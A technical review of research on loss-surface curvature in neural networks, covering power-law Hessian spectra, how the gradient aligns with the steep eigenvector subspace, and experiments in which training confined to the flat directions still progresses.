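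The raw spectra of G and H always agreed in the head, as they did in Papyan's image classifiers. In the tail, they agreed best for batches of 1,024 sequences. The different exponents show that the remainder R still affects the small eigenvalues.

Power-law Hessian spectra also appear in image models. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) reported them for well-trained networks before the language-model measurements. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, found them in convolutional networks and language models, and derived them from a maximum-entropy argument. They also argue that a power-law spectrum still has a robust low-dimensional subspace.

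Leading directions can persist longer than later ones even when the eigenvalues follow a power law, with no sharp break like the one Gur-Ari and colleagues found after nine directions in their MNIST classifier. The spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues is still widest at the top. If the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i, the 11th is 9% smaller than the tenth, while the 1,001st is only 0.1% smaller than the 1,000th. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, wider spacing makes a subspace harder to rotate.

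Meterez and colleagues found that neither the raw nor the rescaled spectra changed much between the midpoint and the end of training. This doesn't show that the top subspace persisted, because eigenvalues can stay the same while the eigenvectors rotate.

### Where the gradient and the remaining loss lie

To measure how the gradient spreads over the spectrum, Meterez and colleagues started a Lanczos run from the gradient itself. They report (uᵢ·g)²/λᵢ, which on a quadratic surface is twice the excess loss along eigenvector uᵢ. In the resolvable part of the tail, this quantity fell as 1/i^β, with β between 0.1 and 0.2 for the rescaled G and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the rescaled H. (They rescaled the gradient to match.)

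These decays are very slow. Theoretical work on power laws often assumes β is above 1, which concentrates the excess loss in the leading directions; with β = 2, the first ten would hold 94% of it. When β is below 1, most of the excess loss lies far down the spectrum.

The gradient itself is much more concentrated, because its squared component along uᵢ is λᵢ times the reported quantity. Combining α = 0.96 with β = 0.15 makes the squared components fall as 1/i^1.11. If this held over all 168 million directions, the first 8,192 would contain about 74% of the gradient's squared length but only 0.02% of the excess loss. The real percentages will differ, because the head does not follow the tail's power law and the measurement does not cover most of the smallest eigenvalues. But the discrepancy is so large that the gradient's alignment with the leading directions is very weak evidence of where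 the remaining loss is.

This use of "excess loss" requires a quadratic approximation that is accurate over useful distances. Meterez and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at a checkpoint with a quadratic built from G and continuing to train on it. They compared the true loss of the resulting model with that of an ordinary run. From the last checkpoint, the quadratic predicted the decrease in loss to within 10% for a further 10%, 9.4% and 5.8% of the original token budget, for batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences respectively. From checkpoints in the first half of training, it stayed that accurate for at most 1.9% of the budget, and in most cases for none of it. The estimates of β from the end of training therefore have some support, but similar estimates from early training would have much less.

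Some alignment also exists within single weight matrices. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) compares the leading singular vectors of a matrix's gradient with the top eigenspace of its Hessian block. In attention and feed-forward layers, the right singular vectors, which are directions in the layer's input, covered much of that eigenspace, more than the left ones did. This is looser alignment than in Gur-Ari and colleagues' work, because a few input directions allow many different weight changes. The study used the same batch for the gradient and the Hessian, so some of the agreement could be specific to that batch.

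### Negative curvature and stability under Adam

The rescaled Hessian of Meterez and colleagues' model had large negative eigenvalues. They were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64 sequences, and significantly larger with batches of 1,024. The eigenvectors for these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the first matrix of the feed-forward layers. The raw Hessian also had negative eigenvalues.

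Meterez and colleagues suspect that nearly dead neurons, which are rarely active, cause extreme eigenvalues in the Hessian rescaled by Adam. These neurons' weights receive almost no gradient, so Adam's ν for them falls towards zero. If √ν falls to 10⁻⁸, the paper's value for ε, the rescaling multiplies the curvature by 50 million. Even a tiny raw curvature can then produce an extreme eigenvalue. The same can happen to the embedding of a token that has not occurred for a long time. Such outliers reflect the optimiser's recent history and are unrelated to the separation of classes.

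Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found much less negative curvature than Meterez and colleagues did. They trained models of 43 million to 787 million parameters and examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. After warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue of the Adam-rescaled Hessian was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. The two studies differ in weight decay and in how they estimate the smallest eigenvalue, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Cai and colleagues cover far more training runs, but Meterez and colleagues resolve each spectrum in much more detail and can locate the extreme eigenvectors within the network.

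Both studies found that language-model training often runs close to the limit of stability. Meterez and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size by factors of up to four under a fixed quadratic approximation, and most checkpoints were within a factor of two of the limit. For training batch sizes of 1 and 64, reducing the batch size caused divergence much as raising the learning rate did, so the limit came mainly from noise. At 1,024, only the learning rate mattered, as in full-batch gradient descent. To get these results, they had to exclude the 1% of sequences with the most extreme rescaled curvature, because nearly every run diverged when those sequences were included.

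Cai and colleagues found that small-batch training was not at this limit. Meterez and colleagues reply that the simulations lasted at most 50 steps, which at small batch sizes covers too few tokens for an instability to appear. The objection is reasonable because noise-driven instability depends on rare, unfavourable batches. Both groups agree that lowering the learning rate can move training away from the limit.

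### Differences between parts of the network

The spectrum of the whole network also doesn't show how the eigenvalues are divided among its parts. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that Hessian spectra vary dramatically across parameter blocks within a transformer, which it calls block heterogeneity. In the paper's experiments, SGD could match Adam on problems without block heterogeneity, such as training convolutional networks, but did worse on problems with it.

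The way Hessian eigenvalues are divided among blocks of parameters affects how much a separate learning rate for each block can help, even when the overall spectrum is the same. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 2, 50 and 100, split between two blocks. If one block has 1 and 2 and the other has 50 and 100, separate rates leave a ratio of only 2 between the steepest and flattest directions within each block. If the blocks have 1 and 50, and 2 and 100, that ratio is 50. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) develops this argument for quadratic problems and gives a case in which Adam could be five times faster than gradient descent.

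Block heterogeneity and token imbalance are competing explanations of Adam's advantage over SGD, though one may contribute to the other. Kunstner and colleagues found that SGD and Adam performed similarly on vision transformers trained on ImageNet, but that Adam did better when they made the classes unbalanced. If the transformer architecture alone caused the gap, SGD should have done worse on the balanced data too. The result supports token imbalance as a major cause of the gap in language models, although other features of text or of the architecture may add to it.

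A large vocabulary also weakens the coupling between the parameters of different classes. When a linear softmax classifier predicts all C classes equally, each example adds (1/C)(1 − 1/C)xxᵀ to the Hessian's diagonal block for each class and −(1/C²)xxᵀ to the block that links two classes. The diagonal blocks are therefore C − 1 times as large as the off-diagonal blocks in magnitude, or 9 times for ten classes and 8,191 times for Meterez and colleagues' vocabulary. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong and colleagues (2025) identify the number of classes as a main cause of this near-block-diagonal structure.

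The curvature that links different layers is too large to ignore. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then repeated the product with the vector's entries outside one layer set to zero. If the layers were independent, the two results would agree within that layer. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, they differed by 94% of the full product's length on average, and their cosine similarity was 0.31.

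In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the difference was 121% and the cosine was close to zero. This second result is less convincing because, for a fixed matrix and a random vector, a layer's own contribution should usually make the two products similar in proportion to its size. A difference well above 100% with a cosine near zero is more like what independent noise in the two products would produce.

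### Ten Lanczos steps on very large models

Meterez and colleagues' model is tiny by current standards, and the measurements on much larger models are far coarser. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, ran ten Lanczos steps on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Granziol and Juarev did the same for an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Both runs measured the raw Hessian without re-orthogonalising the Lanczos vectors.

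For the DeepSeek model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the ten eigenvalue estimates ranged from −82,222 to 21,408. One estimate, at 0.0145, had a weight of 1.0000. The other nine had a combined weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which for 70 billion parameters corresponds to roughly 50 eigenvalues. This is consistent with a spectrum that has a few extreme eigenvalues and nearly all the others close to zero.

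Ten steps can't reveal the shape of that mass. By the λ₁/m² rule of thumb, they resolve eigenvalues only down to around 800 here, and the negative eigenvalues make the resolution worse. Everything smaller merges into the central estimate, so a head of tens of thousands of eigenvalues with a power-law tail could look just like a low-rank matrix plus noise.

The run also cannot show how much of the total curvature is in the bulk, because its central estimate of 0.0145 is consistent with zero. Single-precision arithmetic has a relative error of around 10⁻⁷, so with an eigenvalue near −82,000, errors of about 0.01 are to be expected. If 0.0145 were the true average over 70 billion directions, the total would be about 1 billion, thousands of times more than the extreme eigenvalues contribute. On a sample of news text, the central estimate was 0.000001, which is also consistent with zero and gives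 a total of only about 80,000. Granziol says it remains unsettled whether the Hessian is really low-rank or just has a great many nearly flat directions.

Even the extreme eigenvalue estimates may be unreliable. A typical eigenvalue of a 70-billion-dimensional matrix should have a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, but in the news run, an estimate near −71,500 had a weight of 10⁻¹⁵ and one near −29,400 had 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. These two are probably ghosts caused by rounding errors. Granziol found several ghosts after 25 steps in a smaller model, so he kept the largest runs short.

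The large negative eigenvalues in both studies were surprising because they suggest that a trained model could still lower its loss quickly in some directions. The choice of text may partly explain them. Granziol tested a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Pile, its training dataset, and found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used a larger sample. On other text, a larger sample reduced their magnitude but did not remove them. The effect of sample size is expected because, as Cai and colleagues point out, the smallest eigenvalue measured on a batch is on average below the smallest eigenvalue for all the data. The persistence of negative eigenvalues on other text is consistent with the dependence of R on prediction errors, which should be larger on unfamiliar text.

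Granziol and Juarev also found that a poorly chosen step size ε in their finite-difference method could hide the outliers. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, isolated outliers appeared with ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. They used 0.0001 for the 120-billion-parameter model, but the safe range may differ between models. They also used passages of only 64 tokens and did not know what data OpenAI had trained the model on.

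An experiment by Granziol on a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gives better evidence about the cause of the outliers. It compared 30-step spectra of the trained model on random data and on real news. The spectrum for random data had a large peak near zero and no outliers, while the one for news had outliers and a decay resembling a power law. Larger news samples produced more outliers. The outliers therefore depend on structure in the text as well as on the network and its vocabulary. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that random labels removed the gap in image classifiers.

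### Regression

In regression with squared loss, the matrix Sᵢ in G is the identity, so G is the average of JᵢᵀJᵢ and does not involve classes. G can still have outlier eigenvalues if the gradients of an output are similar across examples, which is the kind of clustering that Fort and Ganguli found for logits.

Even a linear model trained with squared loss can have an outlier eigenvalue in its Hessian. With 100 independent features, each with mean 1 and variance 1, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 101, along the average input, and 99 eigenvalues of 1. The outlier exists because the features share a positive average, as they do after a layer of ReLU units. With q outputs instead of one, the Hessian has q such outliers. All q remain because squared loss, unlike softmax cross-entropy, changes when all outputs rise by the same amount.

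The gradient may align with the outlier eigenvector only briefly. If the weights start equally far from the solution along every eigenvector, the outlier direction accounts for 99% of the gradient's squared length. One step with a learning rate of 1/101 then removes the error along that direction, so the alignment drops to zero and all the remaining loss lies in the flat directions. Noise or a learning rate near the stability limit could keep the alignment high for longer.

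Gur-Ari and colleagues' only regression result is that the gradient g overlaps strongly with the Hessian-gradient product Hg when a network is trained on a noisy sine curve. This supports some form of alignment between the gradient and the Hessian outside classification, but it does not establish a gap in the Hessian spectrum, the number of large eigenvalues, or a top subspace that persists during training.

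### Physics-informed networks

Physics-informed networks learn to satisfy a differential equation. Their loss includes the square of the residual, the amount by which the network's output violates the equation at sampled points. The derivatives in the equation can by themselves give the loss a very wide range of curvatures.

Suppose a model represents a function as u(x) = Σ a_k sin(kx), with k from 1 to 100, and is trained to satisfy u″ = f. Differentiating sin(kx) twice multiplies it by −k², so the squared residual has curvature proportional to k⁴ in a_k. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is therefore 100 million times its smallest. Fitting the same model directly to values of u at evenly spaced points, with squared loss, would make all 100 curvatures equal.

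In the differential-equation problem, no gap separates the largest curvatures from the rest, and the second largest is only 4% below the largest. The gradient can still align strongly with the steepest directions. If every coefficient has the same error, the ten steepest directions hold 61% of the gradient's squared length. The broadest shape in the solution, sin(x), is the slowest to learn because its direction is the flattest. A real network does not have one parameter per frequency, and its loss usually also includes boundary conditions. But the example shows that strong alignment and extreme differences in curvature can occur without classes or a small group of outliers.

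### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine its training data, so the loss surface can change even when the parameters don't. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) tests whether high-curvature subspaces exist in this setting, using two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, on simulated control tasks such as robotics. Both algorithms train one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward, a kind of regression.

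The study measures how much of the gradient lies in the high-curvature subspace throughout training, and how much the subspace at step 100,000 overlaps with later ones. It concludes that the gradients lie largely in a low-dimensional subspace that changes slowly, even though the data changes. The gradient's alignment with this subspace and the subspace's persistence can therefore hold at least partly outside supervised learning.

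Continuous control has no classes to suggest how many eigenvectors to use, so the study repeats the measurements with different numbers of them. A larger subspace always contains at least as much of the gradient, so a high share in the span of the top k eigenvectors does not imply a gap after the kth eigenvalue. The study measures the subspace's persistence only from step 100,000, so it does not show how much the subspace turns before then, when the policy may be changing fastest.

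## Experiments that confine training to the steep or the flat directions

In *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) trained networks with updates restricted to either the top subspace or the directions outside it. The networks stopped improving when they could move only in the top subspace, but trained about as well as with unrestricted updates when they could move only outside it. The gradient's alignment with the top subspace therefore does not show that learning happens there.

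### Projecting every update

The main experiments used three small networks:

- a three-layer fully connected network with tanh units, on 5,000 MNIST images
- a three-layer convolutional network, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images
- a two-layer transformer, on 1,000 sentences from SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative

All three trained with squared loss, batches of 50 and a small constant learning rate. The top subspace had one dimension per class, so it had ten dimensions for the images and two for the sentences.

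Each run began with ordinary SGD. Song and colleagues tracked the alignment of the full gradient by length, smoothed over recent steps. Once it passed 0.95, they switched to one of two projected updates:

Dom-SGD: θ ← θ − ηΠg_B

Bulk-SGD: θ ← θ − η(I − Π)g_B

Here g_B is the gradient of the current batch and Π projects onto the top subspace. They recomputed Π at every step.

At an alignment of 0.95, the first-order approximation predicts that Dom-SGD will keep about 90% of the decrease in loss. Instead, the loss stopped falling in all three networks and rose slowly in the long run. Under Bulk-SGD, the loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD, although the bulk held no more than about 10% of the full gradient's squared length at the switch. The parameters also stayed close to the switching point under Dom-SGD but moved away from it about as fast under Bulk-SGD as under SGD.

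The convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy at the switch, and the transformer only 69%, so this is not an effect of the end of training.

Dom-SGD also stalled in all three networks with cross-entropy loss, and in a VGG11 and a ResNet8 on the CIFAR-10 subset. These repeats did not include Bulk-SGD, so they show that the top subspace is not enough for training, but they leave untested whether training can succeed without it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, partly filled this gap by running both projections on a similar transformer with cross-entropy loss, and they got the same result as the original experiment. Song and colleagues also compared SGD, Dom-SGD and Bulk-SGD on the full MNIST training set. Bulk-SGD matched SGD in training loss and test accuracy, and Dom-SGD improved neither.

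### Earlier tests with one eigenvector or one step

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) had tried a smaller version of this experiment in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for four epochs and then changed the gradient updates. Following only the gradient's component along the top eigenvector led to flatter regions but raised the loss. Removing that component gave about the same loss as SGD, in a sharper region.

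They also measured how the loss changed after a step along the top eigenvector alone. A step of half the normal length lowered the loss by about 2%. A step of twice the normal length raised it by 2.1%, and a step of four times the normal length raised it by 11.1%. The length at which the loss would not change was therefore between half and twice the normal length.

Lowell (2022), in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, extended this kind of measurement to a whole top subspace, and concluded before Song and colleagues that it contributes little to learning. He trained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with full-batch gradients. At intervals he split the gradient into its top and bulk parts, took one step with each part separately, and recomputed the loss. He used C − 1 = 9 top directions, and included only checkpoints where the ninth eigenvalue was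 above 70% of the stability limit 2/η. These are four of his nine combinations of network and learning rate:

| Network | Learning rate | Mean change in loss, top step | Mean change in loss, bulk step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ReLU | 0.001 | +0.0208 | −0.0072 |
| AlexNet, ReLU | 0.001 | +0.0064 | −0.0014 |
| AlexNet, tanh | 0.001 | +0.0025 | −0.0017 |
| AlexNet, ReLU | 0.0001 | −0.0012 | −0.0001 |

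The bulk step lowered the average loss in all nine combinations, while the top step raised it in seven. In the last row, the top step lowered the average loss 12 times as much as the bulk step did, an exception that Lowell doesn't discuss. But the effect of the top step there had a standard deviation of 0.0043, so this average is not reliable. A one-step test also can't show whether a run would stall, so the longer runs by Song and colleagues are stronger evidence.

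Lowell's measurements also support C − 1 as the number of special directions. At the lowest learning rate, the ninth eigenvalue reached at least 69% of the stability limit in every network, while the tenth never exceeded 25%. When he reduced the dataset to two, three or five classes, the number of eigenvalues near the limit was again one less than the number of classes.

He also found that peak sharpness grew in proportion to the number of training images in ReLU AlexNets trained with steps short enough to approximate gradient flow. This is a reason for caution about small datasets, since networks trained on 5,000 images may have less extreme curvature than the same networks trained on a full dataset.

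### A subspace that moves with the parameters

Dom-SGD made no progress even though it recomputed the top subspace at every step and so always had access to the current steepest directions. Its failure is therefore more informative than it would have been with ten fixed directions, where training might have stalled only because the Hessian's top eigenvectors had rotated away from them.

Because Bulk-SGD recomputes the steepest directions during training, a direction it excludes at one step can belong to the bulk later, so a run may still travel along some of the original top directions. Its success therefore shows that a network can train without stepping along whichever directions are steepest at the time, but not that any particular ten directions are irrelevant throughout training.

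The bulk is also almost the whole parameter space. The fully connected network has about 200,000 parameters, and Bulk-SGD excludes only ten directions at each step. Showing that learning happens in the bulk therefore doesn't establish how many directions learning needs. Vigna and Bontemps also found with their ResNet-50 that movement through the bulk doesn't always amount to learning.

### Switching the batch noise off and on

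To find out why the gradient aligned with directions that didn't help training, Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent after 20,000 steps. They kept the learning rate at 0.01, which was low enough to stay below the edge of stability. The alignment quickly dropped from near 1 to near 0. In another run they made the opposite switch, and the alignment returned just as quickly. The training loss and the leading eigenvalues changed smoothly through both switches, so the alignment could appear or disappear with little effect on progress.

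The same contrast held for complete runs. With full-batch gradients from the start, the alignment soon fell to near 0 in all three networks, yet the parameters followed nearly the same path as with SGD. The distance between the two runs was much smaller than the distance either had moved from its starting point.

Smaller batches make the gradients noisier, and reducing the batch size from 5,000 to 50 strengthened the alignment, while the loss curves stayed similar. Adding Gaussian noise to full-batch steps also produced alignment, and more noise made it stronger.

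In the Gaussian experiment, the added noise was equally strong in every direction, and the gradient still aligned with the top subspace. The curvature must therefore be able to produce the alignment by itself once noise has displaced the parameters. Batch noise leaves the cause unclear because it is strongest in roughly the same directions as curvature, so the alignment could reflect the shape of the noise.

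### Large learning rates and sharpness-aware minimisation

Full-batch gradients, which have no batch noise, can also align with the top subspace if the learning rate is large enough. On MNIST with a learning rate of 0.1, the alignment jumped to near 1 as the sharpness reached 20, the stability limit for that learning rate. Song and colleagues then switched to projected updates at step 2,500. Training stalled when the updates were confined to the top subspace, but kept pace with ordinary gradient descent when they were confined to the bulk. With SGD at large learning rates, confining the updates to the top subspace made the loss rise.

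The projections also changed the curvature. In the full-batch run, bulk-only updates raised the sharpness above 20. In the original small-learning-rate run on MNIST, Dom-SGD reduced the sharpness, while Bulk-SGD increased it faster than SGD did. The top component of the updates therefore seems to limit how much the curvature grows, even when it does not reduce the loss.

The training method sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for flat regions by computing each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current parameters. SAM has its own stability limit, and when the sharpness neared that limit in the MNIST network, SAM's updates aligned with the top subspace. Projecting the updates onto that subspace again stopped progress, but projecting them onto the bulk did not.

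### Momentum and Adam

Momentum, which Adam normally includes, adds part of the previous step to each new one. Updates from SGD with momentum and from Adam were less aligned with the top subspace than those from plain SGD. On MNIST, the component in that subspace had 0.5 to 0.8 of each update's length for SGD with momentum, and 0.05 to 0.5 for Adam. Training still stalled when Song and colleagues kept only that component.

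To compare optimisers, they defined an effective learning rate for each subspace. If Π_S is the projection onto subspace S, the rate at step t is

η_S = (θ_t − θ_(t+1)) · Π_S g / ‖Π_S g‖².

This measures how far the update moves against the gradient within S, relative to the size of the gradient there. For plain gradient descent it equals the ordinary learning rate in both subspaces. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training:

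| Optimiser | Transformer, top | Transformer, bulk | MNIST network, top | MNIST network, bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| With momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 | 0.0012 | 0.1005 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 | 0.3317 | 0.4021 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 | 0.0356 | 0.7301 |

Optimisers with a higher effective rate in the bulk trained faster. The rate in the top subspace did not predict speed in this way. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison covered just four optimisers per network, each at a single learning rate.

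Much of the effect of momentum comes from adding up past gradients. With a momentum factor of 0.9, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way eventually produces steps 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as large as without momentum, close to the increase in the bulk. If the gradient keeps reversing, successive contributions partly cancel.

For Adam with momentum, the rate in the top subspace averaged 0.0004 with a standard deviation of 0.0101, about 25 times the average. The updates went sometimes with the gradient and sometimes against it, so the small average doesn't mean that Adam hardly moved there.

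### Training in the bulk from the start

Song and colleagues switched to Bulk-SGD only after alignment had appeared. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, also used it from the first step. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks with squared loss and mostly recomputed the projection every ten steps. Recomputing it only every 100 steps made little difference in their tests, as expected if the top subspace turns slowly.

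The top subspace did contribute at the very beginning of training. After a switch to Dom-SGD at step 30, the loss of an MNIST network kept falling until about step 50. Bulk-SGD was slower than SGD during this period, but it ended with a lower training loss for most switching points and did best when the switch came within the first 30 steps.

On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Bulk-SGD gave similar test accuracy to SGD at low learning rates. With ten directions removed, the convolutional network reached 42.3% to 42.4% at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 42.0% for SGD. The fully connected network reached 38.6% to 39.0% at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 39.7% for SGD. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and there is no estimate of the variation between runs.

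At higher learning rates, Bulk-SGD often diverged. With a learning rate of 0.05 and 20 directions removed, the fully connected network's accuracy was only 18%. The instability occurred with different architectures and activation functions, and with both squared loss and cross-entropy.

Zakarin and Singh attribute the problem to rising curvature. Under SGD, the leading eigenvalues rose and then levelled off, but under Bulk-SGD they kept rising. Bulk-SGD takes no steps along the top k directions, so high curvature there can't directly make it overshoot. But the eigenvalues just below the top k also rose, and once the steepest remaining direction passes the stability limit, Bulk-SGD can diverge just as ordinary SGD would. The top component is therefore a source of oscillation, but it also seems to keep curvature under control.

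### Scaling the two parts separately

Instead of discarding either part of an update, one can give each part its own step size. Zhou and colleagues replaced an update v with

αΠv + γ(I − Π)v,

so that α scales the top component and γ the bulk component. They first tested this on the SST2 transformer, after 4,000 steps of SGD. Changing α between 0.1 and 3 had little effect on the speed of training, but large values caused spikes in the loss. Raising γ to 3 made training much faster. Raising both to 3, which is the same as tripling the learning rate, made it diverge. In this network, the steep directions therefore limited the learning rate, while the flat ones could take longer steps.

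BSFA, their training method, uses α = 0.5 and a larger γ:

| Network and data | γ | Training needed to match the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50 epochs instead of 200 |
| DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 | 4 | 50 epochs instead of 200 |
| ViT-Small on ImageNet | 3 | about half the steps |
| 72-million-parameter LLaMA on WikiText-103 | 4 | about half the steps |
| 134-million-parameter LLaMA on OpenWebText | 2 | about half the steps |

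The experiments in the first two rows used SGD with momentum and computed the top subspace with the Lanczos method, which is slow. One estimate for ResNet18 took 162 seconds, even with the Hessian computed on only 5,000 images. For the transformers, Zhou and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to recent updates. Updates tend to oscillate along steep directions, so these directions dominate the variation. In the SST2 transformer, this method recovered the top two Hessian eigenvectors almost exactly.

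The extra computation made each step 9% longer for the 72-million-parameter model, but total training time still fell from 10.7 to 5.9 hours. Peak memory per GPU rose from 10.2 to 18.2 gigabytes. Storing the extra vectors in four-bit precision reduced this to 11.5 gigabytes but raised the final loss from 2.49 to 2.54.

The language-model results are weaker evidence about the top subspace than the image results. Zhou and colleagues estimated a separate set of 50 directions for each block of parameters, and excluded the embedding and output layers. In the language model that Meterez and colleagues studied, many of the leading eigenvectors of the rescaled Hessian lay in the output layer. The speed-ups show that damping oscillating directions within blocks and taking longer steps elsewhere helps, but not what would happen if one removed the whole model's top subspace.

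*AMUSE* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) connects these results to Muon, an optimiser that rebalances each matrix update so that a few strong components do not dominate it. In a small MNIST network, a much smaller share of Muon's updates lay in the top subspace than of SGD's or AdamW's. Scaling up the bulk part of Muon's updates made training faster, while scaling up the top part could destabilise it.

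Muon can also amplify small movements along steep directions. AMUSE counters this by computing gradients closer to a running average of the parameters, where the gradients have a smaller component in the top subspace. On a Llama model with 720 million parameters, AMUSE matched Muon's final performance, which Muon took 1.51 times as many steps to reach. This model is much larger than those in the projection experiments, but the evidence is indirect because AMUSE never projects out the top subspace.

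Faster training does not always give better test accuracy. Zakarin and Singh tried many combinations of the two step sizes on CIFAR-10. Larger bulk steps gave lower training loss, but test accuracy was best when the top component had relatively more weight. Yet Zhou and colleagues halved the top component and still matched the baseline's test accuracy in a quarter of the epochs. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues found that smaller steps along the sharpest directions usually gave the same or better test results. The effect on generalisation probably depends on the network, the learning rate and the length of training.

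### Training split across workers

In Local SGD, several workers start from the same parameters, take a few SGD steps on different data, and then average the resulting parameters. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) repeated the projection experiment in this setting, with four workers taking five steps each between averages. They trained small networks, similar to those of Song and colleagues, with squared loss on 5,000 examples per task.

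An experiment with Local SGD projected only the combined movement over each round, so the workers could still move freely within the round. Keeping only the top component made training stall or diverge. Training with only the bulk component matched ordinary Local SGD and was sometimes slightly faster. The earlier result therefore doesn't depend on projecting every step.

The differences between the workers also give a cheap estimate of the top subspace. If the Hessian stays constant during a round of τ steps, the variance of a worker's distance from the average along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is proportional to

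σ² [1 + (1 − ηλ)² + … + (1 − ηλ)^(2τ−2)],

where σ² is the variance of the batch noise along that eigenvector. Below the stability limit, curvature pulls the workers back together, which reduces the sum in brackets. But noise is usually much stronger along steep directions. Suppose that σ² is proportional to λ, roughly as measured for squared loss, and compare two directions with ηλ = 1 and ηλ = 0.01. After five steps, the variance is still about 21 times larger along the steep direction.

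Dimlioglu and colleagues stored recent differences between workers and measured how much of the gradient's top component lay in their span, which increased as they stored more differences. For the two image tasks, 24 differences collected with averaging every two steps worked about as well as 48 collected with averaging every five. The Hessian has more time to change when averaging is less frequent, which makes the estimate of the top subspace less accurate. The stored differences often span more dimensions than the top subspace, so removing their span can also remove part of the bulk.

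Finally, Dimlioglu and colleagues used this estimate to scale the two parts of the combined update, after choosing the learning rate that gave ordinary Local SGD the lowest final training loss. Shrinking the estimated top part tended to speed up training, as did enlarging the rest, although the largest increases made the loss noisier. Zhou and colleagues had found that the top part affected stability but hardly affected speed. The results may differ because a learning rate chosen for the lowest final training loss can lie close to the point where oscillations along steep directions begin to slow training.

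## Why the gradient can point where little progress is made

In the projection experiments, the gradient lay mostly along the steep directions of the loss, but training progressed along the flat ones. Batch noise can produce this pattern by repeatedly pushing the parameters off the floor of a steep valley. A learning rate near the stability limit can produce it without noise, because the parameters bounce between the valley walls.

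### A valley with two parameters

In *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, Song and colleagues reproduce the effect with the loss

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

The loss L is steep along the x-axis, with eigenvalue 1,000, and flat along the y-axis, with eigenvalue 1. It is the average of two batch losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy. Each SGD step uses one of them, chosen at random, with a learning rate of 0.0001.

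At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so the cosine of its angle with the steep direction is about 0.999. But the flat direction accounts for 0.125 of the total loss of 0.175.

With full-batch gradients, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999. The steep component of the gradient falls below the flat one within 29 steps, and the alignment is soon close to 0. Nearly all of the training then remains, because y takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

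With SGD, the update for x is

x ← 0.9x ± 0.01y.

Each step, the gradient pulls x a tenth of the way back to zero, and the noise moves it by 0.01y in a random direction. The mean square of x, v, settles where v = 0.81v + 0.0001y², so the typical size of x is 0.023y. The steep component of the gradient is then about 23y, compared with y for the flat component, so the alignment stays near 0.999 however small y becomes.

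Song and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise with a variance of 10, equally strong in both directions. The typical x is then only 0.0007, but multiplying it by the curvature gives a gradient component of about 0.73 in the steep direction. That component doesn't shrink as y does, so the alignment grows during training and typically passes 0.99 once y is below 0.1. So when curvature is high, a tiny displacement can account for most of the gradient, even if the noise is equally strong in every direction.

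### Where the first-order argument fails

The argument that learning happens in the top subspace estimates the decrease in loss from each component of the gradient as η times its square. The following table applies this estimate to SGD on the two-parameter loss, with x at its typical size, and adds the second-order term:

| Average effect of one step | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
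| First-order decrease | 0.0526y² | 0.0001y² |
| Second-order increase | 0.0526y² | almost 0 |
| Net decrease | 0 | 0.0001y² |

In the first-order estimate, 99.8% of the decrease in loss comes from the steep direction, but the second-order term cancels that contribution completely. Most of the cancellation comes from gradient noise. The learning rate is a twentieth of the stability limit, so with a full-batch gradient the second-order term would cancel only 5% of the decrease from that direction.

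Over many steps, the movements along x mostly cancel out, while those along y add up. If updates could change only x, the loss would hover around the same value indefinitely, as it did under Dom-SGD. Updates restricted to y would lower the loss but leave x where it was at the switch, so from (0.01, 0.5) the loss could never fall below 0.05. This floor makes the example an imperfect model of Bulk-SGD, which matched ordinary SGD in real networks. A real network's steep directions can turn during training, so later updates may be able to remove an error left in one of them.

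### Step size and alignment in many dimensions

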